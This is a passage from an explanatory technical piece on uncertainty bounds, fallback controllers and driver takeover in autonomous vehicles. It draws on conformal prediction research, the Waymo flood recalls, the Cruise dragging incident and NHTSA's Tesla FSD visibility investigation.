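With a large step size γ, the bound adjusts quickly but swings between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which gives steadier bounds but extends those three minutes to about half an hour. In one test, which forecast the volatility of share prices, the adaptive method kept its coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed miss-rate setting failed to do so for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

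### Runs of misses and late feedback

At ten forecasts a second, a 10% miss rate allows 3,600 misses an hour, and the guarantee does not require them to be evenly spread. Suppose dense fog arrives suddenly and every error exceeds the largest stored one. With γ = 0.05, the system misses three times before its bound becomes infinite. With γ = 0.005, it misses 21 times in a row, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 32 m in that time. Those 21 misses add less than 0.06 percentage points to the hourly miss rate. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of adaptive methods for planning, because they guarantee an average over time but not safety at each moment.

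Easy driving before the fog can lengthen the run of misses. When forecasts are very accurate, the hits raise α(t) and the bound shrinks until the miss rate returns to about one in ten. If α(t) has risen to 0.3 by the time the fog arrives, there are seven misses before the bound becomes infinite, even with the faster setting.

Coverage can also be correct when the bounds are useless. If the system keeps its 99 clear-weather errors and never adds new ones, in this dense fog it settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine infinite bounds. Coverage is exactly 90%, but every finite bound is wrong. Systems therefore need to replace old errors with recent ones. In the share-price test, Gibbs and Candès calculated each bound from the latest 1,250 trading days.

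An infinite bound would leave a robot with nowhere to go. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), a robot tracked people with lidar and updated its bounds as it moved, but its designers limited the size of the regions it had to avoid. The proof of coverage depends on the bound growing so large after several misses that it must contain the next outcome, and the limit prevents this. The paper acknowledges that coverage is no longer guaranteed and can temporarily fall below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes.

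All these calculations assume that the system detects each miss before it makes the next forecast. But when it forecasts three seconds ahead, it can't measure the first error until three seconds later. By then it has made another 30 forecasts with the old bound, and a car travelling at 15 m/s has covered 45 m.

An object detector may never receive feedback, since nobody labels the objects it misses on the road. Motion forecasts are easier to check because the car can observe where a pedestrian went. But it observes her with the same sensors it used to make the forecast, and if fog makes the tracker lose her, there may be no later position to compare with the forecast. The forecasts most likely to be wrong can therefore be left out of the error count.

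Some newer methods react faster, although they still can't adjust until the first error occurs. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, adjust the step size over time, so engineers don't need to know in advance how quickly conditions will change. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recalculates past predictions as new data arrive, and reports intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

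### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction can adjust the bound before any new errors are available. It gives more weight to past examples that resemble current inputs. If p_old(x) is how common input x was in the stored data and p_new(x) is how common it is now, the weight is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Each stored error then gets a share w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)) of the total weight, where x is the new input. The new input's share goes to an infinite error, as a precaution. The bound is the smallest error for which the shares of all errors up to and including that size add up to at least 1 − α.

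Suppose 90 of the 99 stored errors come from clear air and the nine largest come from fog. The ordinary bound, the 90th smallest error, is then the largest clear-air error. If the car now spends half its time in fog, this bound fails on nearly every foggy forecast and coverage drops to about 50%. Weighting gives each foggy error a weight of 5.5 and each clear-air error a weight of 0.55. For a new foggy input, the bound rises to the largest foggy error.

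The correction makes the bound less stable, because the bound now depends heavily on nine examples. The effective sample size drops from 99 to about 33, according to a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Standard 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases, but only 82.2% when the researchers skewed the mix of test inputs. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8%.

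Outside an experiment, the correct weights are unknown, but engineers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell stored inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability h of being new, the input's weight is h / (1 − h), so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. This method does not require correct answers for the inputs, but it does require a large sample of new ones, which a car does not have in its first seconds of fog.

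The method also assumes a pure covariate shift, and fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian violates that assumption. If none of the stored errors come from fog, the method has no relevant errors to weight more heavily. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) avoids estimating the ratio by using weights that engineers fix in advance, for example to favour recent errors, but coverage can then fall short of the target by an amount that depends on the unknown shift.

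Rahaman and colleagues generate synthetic data to make up for the shortage of real data. They assume that the change depends on something the vehicle can measure, such as visibility or traffic density, and train a generative model to produce examples for each value. The planner calculates its bound from examples that match current conditions, then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real data. The guarantee fails if that difference exceeds the margin.

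### When the controller changes

A robot's inputs also shift when its policy, the rule its controller uses to choose actions, changes. A new policy can take the robot into situations that were rare under the old one. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, studied this shift with a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given action. They used 192 short movements recorded from a real robot arm picking up, pushing and folding objects.

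The model made larger errors on larger movements. To simulate a change of policy, Mittal and Gupta drew 500 calibration examples that favoured small movements and 10,000 test examples that favoured large ones. They increased the difference between the two samples in steps and repeated each test 50 times. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% sets.

| Policy change | Ordinary sets | Correct weights | Estimated weights | Effective sample size |
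|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

After the strongest change, ordinary sets covered just over half of the outcomes, although neither the model nor the arm had changed. Reweighting restored coverage to about 91%. Engineers often cap very large weights to make a bound more stable. Here, a cap of five raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but reduced coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%.

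The loss of coverage is convincing because it follows directly from the link between movement size and error. The recovery of coverage is closer to a best case because no new controller ran, the arm's response to each action stayed the same by design, and the classifier that estimated the weights had exactly the right mathematical form. A real change of policy could also take the arm into positions that the stored data do not contain.

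Error bounds can change a policy. If a car leaves a wider margin around pedestrians, it follows different paths and the pedestrians may react differently, which changes the errors that the bound is meant to cover. Cherenson and Panagou conclude that engineers cannot generally calibrate such margins in advance. In their method, a team of robots carries out a batch of missions with the current margins and measures the errors. The method then calculates new margins, allowing for how much the update could increase the errors.

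*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) tested a similar allowance in two case studies, one with a car and a pedestrian and one with several quadcopters. Margins calibrated once, or by ordinary split conformal prediction, lost coverage as the planner changed. Margins with the allowance kept coverage at the 90% target. The margins that failed were tighter and produced more efficient plans, so a developer who looked only at efficiency would have preferred them.

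### The cost of caution in planning

A wider margin makes a robot take longer routes and can leave it with no route at all. A robot 0.4 m wide can pass through a one-metre doorway with a margin of 0.25 m on each side, but not with 0.35 m. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for the error of an approximate model of the robot, then tightens the planner's constraints by a margin based on that threshold. Any plan that satisfies the tighter constraints in the approximate model also meets the original safety requirement. Higher coverage requires a larger threshold, which leaves the planner fewer plans to choose from.

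In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this drawback by varying the margin along the route. They tested a simulated robot in five environments, including offices and a shopping mall. Its lidar missed 18.8% of glass surfaces, other obstacles were partly hidden, and its position estimate drifted by about half a metre.

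Standard conformal prediction gave the robot the same margin at every place and noise level. In the new version, a small neural network used 20 features, such as passage width and obstacle density, to propose a margin for each point on the route. A conformal step then corrected the proposals using errors from separate calibration data. The resulting margins were wide near obstacles and narrow in open areas.

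| Average over the tests | Standard margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| Added path length | 12.2% | 4.5% |

In the shopping mall, a planner with no conformal margin failed in 24.4% of runs. The learned margin reduced failures to 9.6% and lengthened the path by 3.9%, while the standard margin lengthened it by 9.2%. The robot also spent more of its route within 20 cm of an obstacle (2.9% compared with 1.8%), so its higher success rate came from leaving room where the network predicted it mattered.

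Kumar and colleagues measured the planner's success, path length and clearance, but not coverage, so the planning results do not show how often the margins held. In separate object-detection tests, they report coverage of about 90% with intervals 46% to 54% narrower than the standard ones. They calibrated and tested the planner within the same benchmark, so the results are good evidence about varying a margin within known conditions, but much weaker evidence about buildings or sensor faults absent from the calibration data.

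## From a detected hazard to a safe action

Error bounds and alarms reduce risk only if the planner changes what the vehicle does. The planner can leave more room, slow down, keep a second path open, switch to a simpler controller or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Some of these responses barely interfere with the vehicle's task, so the planner can use them long before a hazard is confirmed.

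Suppose a detector gives a probability p that a shape ahead is a person. Braking has a cost c, from delay and the risk of a collision from behind, and hitting a person has a much larger cost C. The expected cost of driving on is p × C, so the car should brake when

p > c / C

If C is 1,000 times c, the threshold is 0.1%. A perception module that reports only detections above 50% confidence therefore leaves out much of the information the planner needs. But following the rule literally would not work, because few detectors are well calibrated at such low probabilities, and a car that stopped for every 0.1% chance would hardly move. Slowing down disrupts the trip far less than stopping, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. It also gives the car a better look at the shape before it has to either stop or continue.

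When the car drives more slowly, the planner also doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop from 15 m/s but only two seconds from 7.5 m/s. Forecasts of a pedestrian's position are usually more accurate two seconds ahead than 3.5 seconds ahead, so the planner can leave a narrower margin around her. If the margins block every route, slowing down can therefore sometimes open one.

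### A speed that allows a stop

A car can stop for anything it detects if its stopping distance is no longer than its detection range D. With speed v, delay t and braking a, that means

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ D

which gives a highest safe speed of

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × D)

With a range of 50 m, a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within its range is 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car covers 10 m during the delay and 40 m while braking. The table changes one assumption at a time.

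| Change from the basic case | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 m/s |
| Wet road, braking of 3 m/s² | 15.9 m/s |
| Delay of 2 s, because the tracker confirms the object late | 14.5 m/s |
| Detection range of 36 m | 16.6 m/s |
| Oncoming car at the same speed, which also has to stop | 13.5 m/s |

At 25 m/s, which is over the limit, the car in the basic case has 37.5 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at 15.8 m/s (57 km/h).

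D should be the distance at which the car reliably detects an obstacle, which can be much shorter than the visibility in a weather report. In the fog simulation described earlier, lidar reached only about 36 m at a visibility of 50 m. If its map includes signs and lamp posts, a car can estimate D before any obstacle appears by measuring its distance from each one when it first detects it. The estimate needs a safety factor because a reflective sign is easier to detect than a person in a dark coat.

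### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but still drove into the water, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. According to Government Technology, recovering it took most of a day.

Waymo described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the event. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

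In San Antonio, the software identified the hazard but its response failed, so a better score for unfamiliar images would not have saved the car.

Slowing down was a reasonable first step. On a wet road that allows braking of 3 m/s², a car with a half-second delay needs about 63 m to stop from 18 m/s (40 mph), but only 18 m from half that speed. The extra time lets the car examine the water from closer up. But slowing down doesn't make a flooded road passable, so the planner also needs a rule for the last point at which the car can still stop. If the water still looks too deep from 18 m away, the car has to brake there.

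The filing's description of the cause is blank. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water, which fits the behaviour but does not appear in the filing. A designer might have let the car continue because most water on a road is shallow and a sudden stop at 40 mph risks a rear-end collision.

Water depth is hard to measure because cameras and lidar observe at most the surface. A map of road heights can help. If the edge of the water meets the road at a height of 12.0 m and the lowest point of the road is at 11.4 m, the water is about 0.6 m deep at that lowest point. This estimate assumes that the surface is level and the road beneath is intact, and fast-flowing water can make both assumptions false. Fast-flowing water can also push a car sideways at depths the car could drive through if the water were still.

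Earlier in April, another empty Waymo car got stranded in floodwater in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). Government Technology reports that cars carrying passengers had also got stuck in floods in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September, but nobody was hurt.

### Atlanta and the interim remedy

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain and left the faulty response to be fixed later. Starting on the day of the San Antonio event, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding.

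This kind of restriction depends on predicting the hazard. *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. Several Waymo cars got stuck, and one had to be recovered. Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. The company said such alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not keep these cars off the flooded streets.

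The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes the account of one passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out on its own. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, although other cars were moving more easily through the left-hand lane.

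The second incident looks different from the one in San Antonio. A car that enters water at normal speed has probably failed to detect it or has classified it as shallow, so better braking rules alone would not have helped. The traffic in the left-hand lane under the bridge was evidence about depth that the planner either lacked or underweighted. This is one passenger's account, without data from the car, but it suggests that Waymo's difficulties with water included perception as well as planning.

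Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been suspended since late April. Service resumed in Atlanta after a week, and it also resumed in the other cities. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". Weather controls don't address a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the Atlanta newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to one.

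Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA wrote to the company on 11 May. The letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Later public accounts do not make clear whether Waymo has finished the remedy. The company did file a software remedy for a separate recall over closed motorway lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

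### Simpler controllers as a fallback

One way to ensure that a system responds to a detected hazard is to take the decision away from the complex planner. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a switch transfers control to it before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

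Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle then needs 30 m to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, it must also allow for what the advanced controller might do before the next check. In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, travelling 1.5 m and raising its stopping distance to 30.7 m. The switch must therefore act once the gap falls to 32.2 m. Above that distance, the advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the car can still stop in time if that controller makes a mistake.

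The proof covers braking but not perception. It assumes that the data include the obstacle and give its correct distance, so a simple controller that relies on the same camera will drive into the same undetected car. A fallback is more useful if it has its own sensors. Volvo's emergency braking, which was disabled, could have been such a fallback in the Tempe collision.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is a fallback with an independent source of information, a stored map of the terrain. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with this map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It acts as late as it safely can to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. A car has a harder task because its obstacles move and do not appear on a map, and because stopping, unlike climbing, leaves it in other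 people's way.

### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Braking is a crude response to many unfamiliar scenes. A large vision-language model could often suggest a better one, but it may take seconds to respond, and a car at 15 m/s covers 30 m in two seconds. A two-speed monitor therefore uses a fast detector to flag anomalies and a slower model to choose a response. The vehicle has to keep several maneuvers possible while the slower model runs.

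Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, and a lay-by that it must enter at no more than 5 m/s begins 40 m ahead. Braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 33 m to slow to 5 m/s. If it keeps its speed for two seconds while the slow model runs, it has only 10 m left and can no longer use the lay-by. If it brakes at 3 m/s² from the start, after two seconds it is moving at 9 m/s with 16 m left, and it needs only 9.3 m to slow to 5 m/s. It can still pull in, or speed up again if the alarm was false.

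*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) builds this idea into a planner called AESOP. Designers first choose several recovery regions, such as places where a drone could land. At each time step, the planner calculates the normal route and recovery paths to these regions, and requires the recovery paths to share their first K steps. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the robot follows the shared steps while the slow model chooses a region. The paths separate only after step K, so every region that was reachable at the time of the alarm is still reachable when the slow model has chosen. Keeping every region reachable generally makes the robot slow down, as in the lay-by example.

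If at least one recovery path exists at the start and the slow model answers within K steps, AESOP is proven to bring the robot to the chosen region within T + 1 time steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the recovery plan. A larger K allows for a slower model, but fewer sets of paths can share a beginning that long, so the robot has to move more cautiously.

Sinha and colleagues' fast detector uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, then compares it with stored examples from normal operation. This comparison detected anomalies better than asking GPT models to reason about each scene, even when a fairly small language model produced the numbers. The slow model was therefore more useful for choosing a response than for detecting anomalies. The limits discussed earlier still apply, because the slow model never starts if the fast detector misses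 an anomaly.

The proof also doesn't establish that a recovery region is safe when the robot needs it. Knudsen's car in Atlanta chose a reasonable place to pull over, but that place was under water. FORTRESS, a 2025 successor from the same research group, addresses this weakness. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues describe it in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. During normal operation, slow models use observations of the current surroundings to predict possible failures and identify places to retreat to. When an alarm comes, the robot only needs to plan a path to one of these places, avoiding areas that a faster check marks as dangerous.

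FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot, both on synthetic tests and on data from a four-legged robot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real quadcopter. Preparing in advance removes most of the waiting, but the list can go out of date. A drone that picked an empty rooftop ten seconds ago may find people on it, so the last check before landing still has to be fast. These trials used small robots and hazards that the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence about a car in heavy traffic.

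### Choosing where to stop

If no route looks safe, a driverless vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition. Every way of stopping still carries some risk, and the safer places to stop take more driving to reach.

| Way of stopping | What must still work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Brakes | A collision from behind; a blocked road |
| At the roadside | Brakes, steering and detection of objects close to the car | Hitting something on the way there |
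| At an exit or car park | Nearly the whole system | Driving for longer with a fault |

Stopping in the lane can be very dangerous in fog. Suppose a car stops because visibility has dropped to 50 m. A driver approaching from behind at 25 m/s sees it 50 m away, takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 5 m/s² and hits it at about 22 m/s (80 km/h). A better plan is to slow down gradually with the hazard lights on and leave the road while the car can still navigate by its sensors.

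However, moving out of traffic can be worse than staying put. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

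Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. The car responded by moving out of traffic, which would have been sensible if another vehicle had clipped it. One side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car made its final stop only when one of its wheels turned abnormally, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

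The car carried out its software's fallback as designed, but for the wrong kind of collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The companies under investigation paid for the report, but its account of the car's errors is unflattering enough to be credible.

The rule from the start of this section also applies after an unexplained impact. Staying still blocks a lane, but moving could kill someone under the car. If there is even a small chance that someone is there, the car should stay where it is until it has evidence that the space underneath is clear. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay still after more kinds of collision.

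### When many cars stop at once

A stop that is harmless when one car makes it can cause trouble when a whole fleet does the same. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and this time Waymo's cars did stop for the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one halted in front of a spouting manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get past it, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

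Another passenger said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. These stops show that a rule to stop for all potentially hazardous water would be a poor remedy on its own. The car also needs to estimate depth, find another route and choose a stopping place that leaves the passable lane clear. Because the stops happened on city streets and the recall concerned faster roads, they do not show whether Waymo had changed the software at fault in San Antonio.

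The same storm reached many cars within minutes, so their stops were not independent. Many Waymo cars similarly stopped at junctions in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services during an earthquake, flood or fire. In Wuhan in April 2026, a system fault left more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars standing in traffic, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

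An operator can lower this risk by taking cars off the road before conditions get bad. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service for the rest of the day, but the Chronicle reported that stalled cars were already clogging the streets by then. Five days later, Waymo closed its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

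## Warning a human driver in time

Waymo can take a whole fleet off the road before a storm. A privately owned car with automated steering usually has a driver, and its main fallback is to warn the driver when the software can no longer handle the conditions. A driver who has been reading or watching a film needs several seconds to resume driving, so even a correct warning can come too late.

### Displays and takeover requests

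An uncertainty display continuously shows how reliable the system is, for example with a row of bars on the dashboard that shrinks as snow gets heavier. It requires no response, but a driver who notices the change can put their phone away and start watching the road long before anything goes wrong. A takeover request requires the driver to resume control by a deadline.

Unlike a display, a takeover request needs an alarm threshold, and setting it to warn earlier also causes more false alarms. But a display helps only drivers who look at it. Using both can help, because a driver who already knows from the display that the system is having difficulty has less to work out when the request comes.

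A driver using a Level 3 system depends on the takeover request to know when to take control. A driver using a Level 2 system should already be watching the road, so an alert about poor visibility is an extra safeguard, but the absence of an alert may suggest to the driver that the system can handle the conditions.

### From the alert to the brake

A driver has to notice an alert, look at the road, understand the situation and act. The table gives an illustrative split of a five-second response among these steps for a car travelling at 29 m/s (about 65 mph).

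| Step | Time | Distance travelled | Possible causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 s | 14.5 m | A silent icon, loud music |
| Look at the road | 1.0 s | 29 m | A phone or book to put down |
| Understand the situation | 2.5 s | 72.5 m | Heavy traffic, an alert that gives no reason |
| Steer or brake | 1.0 s | 29 m | A reclined seat, feet away from the pedals |

The car travels 145 m in those five seconds. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, a stopped lorry comes into view only 1.7 seconds before the car reaches it. If the alert comes only when the lorry appears, the driver will be ready to act about three seconds after the collision. Low visibility itself therefore has to trigger the alert.

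Detecting poor visibility also takes time. If the monitor needs t_m seconds to recognise the fog, the driver needs t_d seconds to respond and the car then brakes at a, it can stop only if the obstacle is at least this far beyond the point where the fog begins:

D = v × (t_m + t_d) + v² / (2a)

If the monitor takes two seconds to issue a warning, the driver takes five seconds to respond, and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the total stopping distance D is 287 m at 29 m/s. The car travels 58 m of that during the monitor's delay.

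The car can reduce this distance by braking gently as soon as it alerts the driver. At 3 m/s², it slows from 29 to 14 m/s during the driver's five seconds and covers about 108 m instead of 145 m. The lower speed helps even more after the handover, because the driver has to see through the same fog. At 14 m/s, a driver who reacts to an obstacle in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 41 m, within the 50 m of visible road. At 29 m/s, the same driver needs 128 m.

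Test-track experiments support alerting drivers early. Drivers who received a takeover request before the hazard came into view resumed control safely and performed much as they did after a long period of manual driving.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. With nothing else to do, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, they took between about 3 and 21 seconds, with a median of 6.1. A five-second allowance would have been too short for more than half of the drivers who had been reading. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designing handovers around the average driver. The slowest times probably overstate the delay in an emergency, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry.

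Results also depend on what counts as taking over. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), a simulator study, drivers had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on the wheel. A driver can push a button well before understanding the traffic. In other experiments, on real roads, a hidden person drove a car that appeared to drive itself. Drivers responded faster there than in simulators, but they needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in manual driving. A car at 29 m/s travels 435 m in that time.

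In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), 20 drivers used a car of this kind in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area and responded faster with practice. But owners of better automated systems get less practice.

Designers can give the driver more time if the car can keep driving in the meantime. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, normally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) used a 30-second limit because its drivers might have been asleep. The simulated car raised the reclined seat, showed a red steering wheel and gave a spoken instruction to take over. A warning tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously from 25 seconds, and at 30 seconds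 the car stopped.

At 29 m/s, a car covers 870 m in 30 seconds. It can warn the driver 30 seconds before a mapped motorway ends, but to give the same notice of a sudden fog bank, it needs a report from a weather service or a car further ahead.

### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the camera images were no longer clear enough and warn the driver. Regulators call this software the degradation detection system.

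In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had narrowed the possible defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

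NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again either failed to detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert that depends on detecting the vehicle ahead would fail in this situation, but NHTSA's summary does not explain what triggers Tesla's alerts.

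Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

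A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust. Nine may also be an undercount, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The cases do show one way the warning can fail, and NHTSA is concerned that the updated monitor may fail in the same way.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes a review of six more incidents. This step could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

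NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It asked for the time between an obscured area first coming into view and the system recognising it, and for the times from recognition to the alert and to disengagement. Those intervals would show how much of the available time passes before the software alerts the driver.

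NHTSA also asked about Tesla's decision in 2024 to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. A gentler alert annoys drivers less, so the change may be sensible if most alerts are false. But a driver who is looking at a phone won't notice an alert that makes no sound.

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate investigation of FSD. This is a fair description of a Level 2 driver's duty, but the argument is more convincing for fog, which an attentive driver can see, than for glare. A driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see the road well while the sun blinds a camera, and so has no reason to suspect a problem.

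NHTSA also listed public statements that might give drivers a different impression from the official warnings. Elon Musk, for example, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Musk has also defended the choice of sensors. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information and would make the car less safe. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA has asked for the evidence.

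The document named in Electrek's headline is an internal Tesla paper that NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the paper almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but a title is weak evidence for such a confident claim.

Tesla's detailed defence during the first stage of the investigation is not public. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that disclosure would help its competitors, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response.

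As of early December 2026, the public record shows neither a recall nor a decision to close the engineering analysis. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September. These included the questions on the details of each crash, the design of the alerts and the efforts to reduce false detections.

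### Experiments with uncertainty displays

A display could give drivers back some of the time they lose when an alert comes late. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself through snow, and one group saw seven bars that showed how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took control faster when needed than drivers without the bars, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

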